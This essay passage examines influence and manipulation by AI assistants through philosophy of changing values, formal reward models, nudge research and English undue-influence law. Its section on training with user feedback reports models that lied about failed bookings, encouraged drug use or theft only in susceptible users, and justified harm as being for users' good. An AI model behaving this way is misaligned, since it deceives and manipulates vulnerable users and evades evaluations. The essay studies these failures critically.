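Frankfurt's and Christman's tests both depend on whether the person approves, and someone whose values change may answer differently before and after the change. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices such as having a child, which can change what people care about in ways they cannot foresee. A woman who doesn't want children may become a mother who can't imagine life without them, and neither standpoint is obviously the right one for judging the choice.

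Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, it is hard to say whether she should keep her promise to his younger self or do what he now wants.

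An influence can make people approve of it, so ranking influences by later approval would put the most complete manipulation near the top. People regret manipulation that half works but may be grateful for manipulation that works completely. Regret is better evidence than approval because people feel it despite the influence. Researchers who look for distorted value judgments in real conversations also have to deal with approval that the influence itself produced.

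Requiring people to approve a change of values beforehand would protect Dana from this, but it would also rule out arguing a bigot out of his bigotry without his prior approval. A man who despises his immigrant neighbours will not agree in advance to become fond of them. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work towards a value they only partly grasp, such as a student who takes a music class in the hope of coming to love music. These people approve beforehand, at least of the direction of the change. But many people change for the better without trying to, and few who have outgrown a prejudice wanted to lose it beforehand.

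We could ask people to approve the method of influence in advance, instead of the result. The bigot may accept that he should listen to evidence and answer objections, even if he is sure that they won't change his mind. Dana may agree to let the assistant argue with her but not shame her. This seems the best use of advance approval, though a man who refuses to hear any evidence about his neighbours could still block a change that would improve him.

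### A model in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the same problem mathematically. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her of them. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

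The usual model for such training is a Markov decision process. It has a set of world states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. The aim of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps. The reward function represents what the person wants and stays fixed.

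A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in. It consists of ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩, with two changes to the usual parts:

- *T*(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- *R*(θ; s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give, when in cognitive state θ, to a step in which action a leads from state s to state s′.

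An action can now change the person as well as the world, and different versions of the person can score the same action differently. A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects these scores, such as beliefs, emotions, preferences and values. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The developer then has to decide which versions' scores to count.

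### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his natural outlook. With his natural outlook, Bob scores a step of conspiracy content at −100 and a step of nothing at +10. As a believer, he scores them at +100 and −100.

Suppose that the system maximizes the scores that Bob gives at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

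Σ *R*(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

If the system shows him conspiracy content throughout, the reward is −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H.

| Horizon | Always influence Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob therefore maximizes reward at any horizon of three steps or more. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

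The model has no common scale for comparing natural Bob's scores with those of Bob the believer. Natural Bob might give the first step −10,000 instead of −100 to reflect how much he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, but Bob the believer could then raise his own scores in reply.

Adding up scores from different selves can even favor a choice that every self ranks lower. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one state gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the other state gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by five points. Over two steps starting in the first state, inaction totals 10, while influencing the person once and then stopping totals 25.

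These numbers are made up, but the pattern is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and influence that can't be reversed. They prove that if the average reward per step is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence the person, because the initial loss of reward happens only once and the gain repeats at every step.

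A shorter horizon would avoid this influence on Bob, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Suppose instead that the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. Doing nothing then earns 10H and influencing him earns −100H, so the system leaves him alone. This works only because the developer recorded his preferences before he saw any conspiracy content. If he had already been a believer, the system's best policy would be to keep showing him the content and to convert him again if he drifted back to his natural outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because he will say he wants the content as long as the system keeps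 him a believer. The objective would also hold natural Bob to his starting views even if he later had good reason to change them.

### Eight ways of deciding whose scores count

The paper compares eight notions of alignment. One of its test cases adapts another of Parfit's examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him, and he will dislike the life once he becomes a poet. The table gives the best policy for Derek and for Bob under each notion, assuming that Bob starts with his natural outlook and that the horizon is at least three steps.

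| Notion | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as they are then | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
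| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not change how the person would have developed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable cognitive state, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

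Real-time reward and final reward fail because they reward the system for changing people. Final reward formalizes approval afterwards. Under it, a single step is enough to justify converting Bob, because once converted he rates that step 100, whereas he would rate it only 10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it.

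Initial, natural shifts and myopic reward fail because they evaluate Derek's new life by preferences he will no longer have by then. Privileged reward does the same if the developer chooses Derek's ambition as the standard. Privileged reward would be attractive if a developer knew which cognitive state was the right one, but that is the question we started with. Natural shifts reward also means giving up on helping people develop further than they would have by themselves. Carroll and colleagues count encouraging Derek as a failure, but they say such verdicts are their own judgments, and someone who thinks good poetry is worth an unhappy life could disagree.

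Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both mistakes but often leave the system no option except inaction. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every cognitive state, or self, in Θ expects at least as much total reward from it as from inaction. From those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But a single dissenting self can block an influence, and that self may be the bigot whose mind we hoped to change. It may even be a self that would exist only if the system had manipulated the person.

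### Why the same numbers fit a good story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energized, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the nudge changes Diana just as the content changes Bob. Most of us want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would want the trainer to get Diana off the sofa. A rule that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat both cases the same way.

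One could reply that the model leaves out too much, such as whether Diana hired the trainer for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions. In their formalism, people can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another, so Diana can't explicitly express a wish for someone to change her mood. Allowing such scores might distinguish her case from Bob's. However, the researchers doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant to every kind of influence.

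I think the most important thing missing from the model is information about how an influence works. *T* gives the probability that an action turns natural Bob into a believer, and that probability could be the same for a sound argument as for a forged document. Θ similarly combines beliefs, moods and values, although Diana has mainly changed her mood and Bob has mainly changed his beliefs. A richer model could separate these, but the distinction between honest and manipulative methods would have to come from outside the model.

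### Limiting the size of the influence

A developer who can't say which changes are good might at least limit how large they are. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call this bounded influence. They compare the AI's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀, which stands for how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The gap at step t is the distance *d* between the preferences that we would expect under each policy:

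Δ(t) = *d*(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The AI must keep the sum of the gaps across all steps at or below a budget *B*, and the gap at any single step at or below a maximum δ.

A sudden change of mind can seem entirely justified. Suppose Ines asks an assistant how to cook a lobster, and then whether lobsters feel pain. It describes the experiments on both sides. She looks up two of them, argues with the assistant, and goes to bed convinced that suffering matters in any animal capable of it. Over the next year she changes what she eats and which charities she supports. A weekly survey measures the weight she gives to animal suffering on a scale from 0 to 10. Her score is now 6, and without the conversation it would have stayed at 2.

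Her gap is 4. If the limit per step is 1, the assistant broke it in one evening by answering her question honestly. Spreading the conversation over several months would not have kept it within the limit, because the formula compares Ines with where she would have been, not with where she was the week before. The formula therefore caps how far she can ever move, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

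The total budget has a similar problem. A gap of 4 uses 4 units every week, so it uses up a budget of 100 in 25 weeks, even if Ines never speaks to the assistant again. A swindler who moves her by 4 for two weeks, just long enough to empty her savings account, uses only 8 units.

Measuring the change from one week to the next would fix the counting, because Ines's change of mind would then count only once, as 4 units. But it would still exceed a limit of 1 unit a week, while a patient manipulator could stay within the limit by moving her a tenth of a point at a time.

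The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If Ines's baseline includes a well-informed friend who would have told her the same things, the gap disappears. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where existing preferences encode harm, as with discrimination, addiction or violence. So choosing a baseline already involves deciding which influences are legitimate, which the limit was supposed to let us avoid.

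Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the proposal, and another suits Ines's case better. It says the system should not be expected to make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. Ines's beliefs about lobsters are now more accurate, whereas Bob's beliefs about the world are presumably less so. This constraint does not cover purely moral disagreement, but it separates these two cases, which a limit on the size of the change cannot do. A size limit might still be useful as an alarm, because a developer has good reason to read the transcripts if its assistant greatly shifts the values of thousands of users in the same direction.

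### Training a model on users' approval

Developers usually pay people to rate a model's answers, but users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on this feedback might do. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got strong approval and away from those that got strong disapproval.

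Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of earning approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, or suggested they might not want to travel after all. It left out the drawbacks when users were unsure about trying something harmful, and it agreed with political opinions no matter how extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, also became much more harmful after this training.

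Realistically, not every user in the therapy conversations would reward such encouragement, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did, down to 2% of the total. The background information implied that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice, even when the researchers removed the hint about gullibility.

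We would expect this from the theory, because a model gets the highest reward by treating each user in whatever way that user rewards. It is also good evidence of manipulation on the "as if" account. Williams and colleagues gave one trained model two users who differed only in character, and it encouraged one and gave the other proper advice.

The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from learning to lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

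Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved models' scores on these tests but did not make them much safer in the therapy conversations. A developer who relied on average scores could therefore release a model that behaves well except with the few users least able to resist it.

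The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often showed willingness to deceive people for their benefit. This is weak evidence about the model's motives, because such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers. But it suggests that asking a model to explain itself is a poor check on well-meant manipulation.

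The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The conversations were one or two exchanges long, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to test whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. The researchers also did not measure lasting changes in values. In the therapy conversations, the users already wanted to do the harmful things the model encouraged.

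Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and harmful behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered real users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, and concluded that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

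## Nudges: the ethical dispute and the field trials

An assistant can change what people choose just by listing one option first or making it available with a single click, without flattery or lies. Shops, employers and governments have long done the same with shelves, forms and letters. Philosophers have argued about whether this is fair, and economists have measured how well it works in trials on millions of people.

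### What counts as a nudge

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the way options are presented to people. They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, but one that bans cake or doubles the price of cake is not.

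Because the definition restricts changes only to "economic" incentives, it doesn't exclude making customers spend forty minutes on the phone to cancel a subscription, which neither removes the option nor changes its price. Sunstein calls this kind of friction "sludge". A stricter definition of nudging excludes it by also ruling out making an option much harder to choose.

Some nudges inform people, as when a canteen prints calories beside each dish. This is close to informing in the strict sense if every dish has a label, but labelling only the cakes begins to steer people.

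Defaults work through inertia. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme and lets them leave by ticking a box, people who mean to think about it later stay in. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways a default can work, for example by looking like a recommendation or like what everyone else does.

Other nudges use framing or social pressure. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. A tax office can write to tell late payers that most of their neighbours have already paid.

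Hansen and Maaløe Jespersen instead sort nudges into four types, based on whether a nudge works on automatic or reflective thinking and whether the person can see what it is doing. This separates some nudges that the other division groups together, such as a default with a note explaining it and the same default without one.

### Whose judgment decides?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Gingerich (2015), object that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". They think that, to the extent that a nudge is an attempt to undermine someone's control over her deliberation, it threatens liberty at first sight as much as open coercion does. Jeremy Waldron finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's enthusiasm for nudging. Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark", and argued that people must be able to unmask them.

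These objections hardly apply to an honest calorie label, which gives people information to reason with. They apply much more to the surgeon. Her two sentences are both true and state the same fact, so if the patient's answer depends on which one he hears, something other than the risk has determined it. Defaults are harder to classify. An employee who has never thought about pensions has no judgment about them that a default could corrupt, but the default replaces the judgment she might have formed with her employer's.

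Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them. A patient whose surgeon emphasises the chance of survival may sensibly infer that she thinks the operation worthwhile. But Parmer also warns that a designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. If the surgeon is paid per operation, she profits when that inference leads the patient to agree to surgery.

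Sunstein's main reply is that options have to be presented in some way. The canteen, for example, has to put something at eye level. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he says that people keep their agency because they can still choose otherwise, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture.

Hausman and Welch answer that deliberately shaping choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if an accidental arrangement would have swayed people just as strongly (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They admit that an honest argument may also succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but they think its aim still differs greatly from that of deliberate shaping.

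Sunstein is right that arranging options can't be wrong in itself, because some order is unavoidable. Once the canteen manager knows that position matters, leaving the cakes at eye level is also a decision, and she is still responsible if she shuffles the trays. But it doesn't follow that any particular arrangement is acceptable. If she puts the dish with the highest profit margin first, she has to defend that choice.

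Yashar Saghai defended nudges in 2013 by arguing that real nudges are easy to resist. He holds that an influence leaves people substantially in control if they could easily avoid doing what it encourages when they don't want to do it. Saghai ties this to their ability to notice the pressure and hold back the impulse. Noticing may matter less than it seems, since someone who dislikes cake will walk past it without thinking about where it is.

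The condition "if they didn't want to" is difficult because it assumes that people already know what they want. People with a settled wish can act on it, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that suggests they do, since susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. An employee with no view about pensions has no settled wish that would lead them to resist. Resisting is also harder for someone who is ill, exhausted or unable to follow the form, so a default that most people can easily escape may keep those with the most to lose from opting out.

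Defenders also say that nudges can be public. Thaler and Sunstein borrow from John Rawls the principle that a government should not adopt a policy it could not defend openly to its citizens. Hansen and Maaløe Jespersen argue that passing this test does not make a nudge acceptable. A town could vote openly to flash subliminal messages against littering, but the vote would not help passers-by notice them. *Transparency and nudging* therefore distinguishes disclosing in public records that a government uses nudges from making each nudge visible at the moment of choice. Only the second gives people a chance to respond to the nudge, and if Bovens is right, it may also stop the nudge from working.

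### How much nudges change

The best-known estimate of the average effect of nudges comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), in which Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They first reported *d* = 0.45 and later corrected it to 0.43. Here *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, measured in standard deviations. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about two thirds of the other group.

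Pooling published studies is risky because researchers and journals tend not to publish studies that find no effect. Mertens and colleagues found a moderate bias of this kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe and reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how results go unpublished. They ran the analysis once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

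| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as labels, rewording and social comparison | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues' title slightly overstates their results. Across all the results, the data fit an average effect and no average effect about equally well, and the most precise results weakly favour an effect. The evidence against an effect is much stronger for information and assistance nudges. It remains unclear whether structure nudges have an effect, since the corrected estimate could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.43. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that corrections can also go wrong if they assume too much or too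 little bias.

An average across studies of pension defaults, menu labels and reminders may not mean much anyway, because it doesn't describe the effect of any one of them. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) make variation their main objection in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Conti and colleagues report a later synthesis of fourteen meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that had the same problem. Its average effect was 0.27, which became 0.29 after one correction for bias and 0.004 after another.

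*Small on average* (Busch, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food choices in which changing the default or what was available was consistently more effective than labels and information campaigns.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies. Two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies, gave them the results of every trial they had run, published or not. The 126 trials that met their criteria covered 23 million people. Typical nudges were simpler letters, reminders and comparisons with other people. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with 26 from academic journals.

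In the journal trials, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, from an average of 26%. In the government trials, the increase was 1.4 points, from an average of 17.2%. The journal trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people receiving each nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. More than four times as many journal trials fell just past the usual threshold for statistical significance as just short of it, as we would expect if failures stay unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the whole gap to this selective publication in their working paper, but in the later published version they attribute about 70% to it and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

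I find 1.4 percentage points the most trustworthy estimate in this literature, but it applies to letters and emails. DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults, which the agencies could seldom change. An effect of 1.4 points is still not negligible, because a letter to a million people would change what 14,000 of them do, at almost no cost.

Nudges mostly change people's choices, and the evidence here does not suggest that ordinary nudges give people new values. Conti and colleagues argue that a nudge changes the conditions under which someone chooses but leaves their beliefs and feelings much the same, so behaviour tends to revert unless it has become a habit. The effect of letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' fades by 10 to 20% a year once the letters stop. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, likewise finds that environmental nudges have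 lasting effects that weaken with time. A pension default can last for decades, but only because people do not revisit the choice.

### Defaults that announce themselves

Bovens suspected that nudges depend on people being unaware of them. Researchers test this by giving one group a default and another group the same default with a message explaining its purpose. Bruns and colleagues pooled 23 publications reporting such tests, with 15,855 participants. People who saw the message followed the nudge slightly more often than those who didn't (0.12 standard deviations).

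The increase is doubtful. Two of the corrections for publication bias removed it, though a third enlarged it. It also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. Some messages asked participants outright to help the researchers, which is more of a request than a disclosure. The safer conclusion is that disclosure doesn't noticeably weaken a default, though the evidence for this comes mainly from online experiments with little at stake. Of the 117 results, 103 concerned defaults, so we know very little about the effect of disclosing framing or social pressure.

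Defenders of nudging welcome this finding, and designers who lose nothing by explaining a default have no good reason to hide it. But the finding also means that the explanation did not help people resist the default. That is harmless if they kept it because they were content with it, but if they kept it because reading a notice is easier than making a decision, a notice is poor protection against a default that serves the seller. To find out which reason applies, experimenters would need to know what each person wanted beforehand and check whether disclosure helps those who wanted something other than the default.

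### When an assistant arranges the options

Dana asks an AI assistant to find someone to check on her father on weekdays. Forty agencies serve his town. The assistant names four, lists one first, mentions that many families choose it, and offers to book a visit for Tuesday. When she hesitates over the price, it gives the price per day instead of per month.

Each of these moves has an older equivalent in a shop or on a form, but now one system makes all of them for one person and adjusts them as she answers. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this kind of influence a "hypernudge". A salad bar in front of the lasagne stays there for every customer, whereas a hypernudge uses data about a person to keep rearranging what she sees, and learns from how she and everyone else respond. Yeung was writing about data-driven systems such as search engines, before today's assistants existed, but her description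 suits assistants well. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examines one ability that a hypernudge would need, forecasting how people will respond to classic framing problems in a chat.

Sunstein discusses similar technology, which he calls "choice engines", meaning AI systems that help people choose by fitting recommendations to their circumstances. A car buyer may give too much weight to today's price and too little to ten years of fuel costs. A choice engine could work out the total cost for the distance she drives. Sunstein also considers manipulation by such systems a danger. The same system could identify buyers who never think about fuel and show them the cars that use the most.

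Yeung expects hypernudges to be very powerful. The field trials give some reason to doubt this, since ordinary nudges had smaller effects than confidently predicted when they were measured properly. Experiments on tailoring arguments to individuals have also had mixed results. But a long conversation gives an assistant many attempts. If each nudge has a one in twenty chance of moving Dana and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works over twenty messages, with one nudge in each, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She may grow wary after the first few, which would lower the figure, though it would be higher if the assistant learned from each refusal.

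The old defences of nudging are weaker here. The assistant has to put some agency first, but unlike a canteen, it can ask Dana whether she cares most about price, nursing experience or having the same carer every day, and sort the list by her answer. The default Tuesday visit is easy to resist because she can turn it down with one word, but she can't pick an agency she has never heard of. Hiding thirty-six agencies behind a list of four is therefore a nudge only if she knows she can see the rest.

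Publicity is also harder to achieve with an assistant. Anyone can see a canteen's shelves, and a regulator can read a pension form, but only Dana sees her conversation, and the next user may get a different list. Dana would learn almost nothing from a general notice that the assistant personalizes its answers. It would be much better for the assistant to write, "I put this one first because it is the cheapest with a good inspection report." Dana could check that reason and disagree with it, so the assistant would be persuading her openly instead of relying on the order of the list. If an agency had secretly paid for first place, the stated reason would also be false.

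In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested the wording of explanations for recommended items. They had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Half of the recommended items had a green credential, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each item.

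When the explanations mentioned only the person's own preferences, 51% chose a greener item. The share was 54% when the explanations named the credential, which is not a reliable difference. It rose to 69% when they described the credential's benefits, such as less landfill waste, and to 67% when they said that other customers had chosen the item for its credential. Almost all of the effect therefore came from what the model added to the bare fact of the credential.

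Halimeh and colleagues say that this preserves autonomy because the options stay the same. That answers only part of the objection. They instructed the model to state what similar customers had actually done, but the items had invented brand names. The hotel details they describe collecting were facilities, location, certificates and the like, with no mention of bookings. Their accuracy checks compared the environmental claims with those details. The claims about other customers therefore seem to have had no data behind them, and inventing a social norm is deception even when the cause is good. A shop could end up making the same false claims just by telling its assistant to mention what other people buy.

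Participants in all four groups were equally satisfied with their choices, and those who read about benefits found the decision easier. A company that monitored only satisfaction would not notice that it was steering people's choices.

An effect of 16 to 18 points is large, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. Each group had about 130 people, fewer than in the typical journal trial that DellaVigna and Linos examined. The items on offer suited each person about equally well, so a small push could decide the choice. It may have less effect on Dana, who cares a great deal about who visits her father. Each participant made a single choice, and only the wording varied, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when an assistant adds its own ordering and defaults over a long conversation.

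Assistants increasingly make the choice themselves. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a screen as a person would, and had them choose between products. Defaults and social cues both shifted choices towards the target product, regardless of the model's size or developer. Setting the agents to reason more seemed to weaken one effect and strengthen the other, so extra reasoning does not reliably protect against both. If Dana leaves the booking to such an agent, an agency's website could steer the choice with a pre-ticked box that she would never see.

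## How courts identify undue influence

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract because one party abused influence over the other. People have given away houses and life savings under someone else's influence. English judges have applied the doctrine since at least 1807, so they have had to decide many cases that the philosophers' definitions leave open.

The doctrine of undue influence comes from equity, a body of law that courts developed to soften the stricter common law. The common law already had a principle of duress, which at first covered little more than physical violence. Lord Nicholls describes equity's addition in *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a House of Lords decision on eight appeals about wives who had pledged their homes for their husbands' debts. He says that people try to persuade one another all the time, and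 that the law limits the means they may use. Judges therefore look at "how the intention was produced", in the words of an 1807 judgment, and someone who understood a document and wanted to sign it may still have a claim.

Lord Nicholls describes two broad forms of unacceptable conduct. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another. In a close relationship, one person may go along with whatever the other suggests, so a court may find no threat, lie or argument to examine.

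The remedy is to undo the transaction, so the recipient gives back the money or land. The court need not find that anyone acted dishonestly.

### A willing gift to a sisterhood

Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave the sisterhood almost all her property. After she left, she sued the superior, Miss Skinner, to get the property back. The trial judge found no undue influence. According to a February 1887 report in The Spectator, he heard that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good though not legal advice, and knew exactly what she had done.

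Later that year, the Court of Appeal took a different view in *Allcard v Skinner*. Lord Justice Lindley found no proof that anyone had exerted influence over her beyond what came with their positions in the sisterhood. She had given willingly, out of devotion to its work. He nevertheless held that she had acted under a pressure she could not resist while it lasted, and that she could have reclaimed her gifts once she was free of it. She still lost, because she sued about six years after leaving.

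The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) quotes two judges' reasons for intervening without proof of a wrongful act. Lord Justice Cotton wrote that public policy requires courts to prevent people from abusing close relationships. Lord Justice Lindley gave a more practical reason: influence inside a close relationship is often impossible to prove, so courts made the recipient of a gift prove that he or she had not used it. A user who suspects an assistant of having a hidden aim has a similar difficulty, because the user can see only the conversation and not the company's instructions or training records.

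Lord Justice Bowen said that the rule binds the conscience of the recipient, who may keep the gift only if the giver had a full and free opportunity to get outside advice. It does not limit what she may do with her property, and this was his answer to the concern that treating an intelligent adult's gift as suspect is insulting. Nobody independent had told Miss Allcard that her promise to give everything had no legal force, or that she could not recover the property if she left. Lindley thought it impossible to say what she would have done had she known.

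This approach also avoids a difficulty that arose with changing values. Miss Allcard at first approved of her gifts and later regretted them, and philosophers disagree about which attitude should count. The judges could leave that question open and ask whether anyone had given her the chance to think independently when she made the gifts.

### The two facts that call for an answer

Courts can't reopen every present to a parent or a priest. Normally, a person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But in *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that proof of two facts will usually be enough unless the other side has a satisfactory answer:

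1. The person placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party acquired ascendancy over them.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship between the two doesn't readily account for it.

The court may then infer that the other party abused the influence, and that party has to produce evidence against the inference. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence. Lord Nicholls treats the presumption as a way of handling evidence, in a speech that the High Court quotes at length in *De Wind v Wedge* (2008). The judge still weighs all the evidence at the end of the trial.

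In some relationships, such as those between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, the law presumes influence and accepts no evidence to the contrary. If a patient gives her doctor a house, she doesn't have to prove that she trusted him, but he can still try to show that she gave it freely. A bank and its customer don't usually have such a relationship, though in exceptional cases they may.

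A relationship of trust does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Lord Nicholls thought people would rightly ridicule the law if it presumed undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present or a client agreed to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation must be, but a claimant does not strictly have to show any disadvantage. The law thus separates process harm from outcome harm, though people rarely go to court over a transaction that turned out well.

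Academic writers have tried to find a single idea behind the cases. *Defendant-sided unjust factors* (2018) bases undue influence on the abuse of deferential trust, and duress on an illegitimate threat. But trust doesn't explain every case. In the Estates Gazette's report of *Macklin and others v Dowsett*, a man living in a caravan had sold his land to the Macklins in return for a right to stay there rent-free for life. His planning permission for a bungalow was about to lapse, and he couldn't afford to start building. The Macklins paid for the foundations, and he agreed that if he hadn't finished the bungalow in three years, they could make him give up his right to live there in return for £5,000.

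The trial judge saw the parties as a landlord and tenant with opposed interests and no trust between them. The Court of Appeal allowed the tenant's appeal. It held that his dependence was enough to raise the presumption of undue influence, since the Macklins knew he had no money to save the permission and was open to exploitation, and the bargain called for an explanation. This could matter for AI assistants, because a user may come to depend on one without trusting it much.

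### Full, free and informed thought

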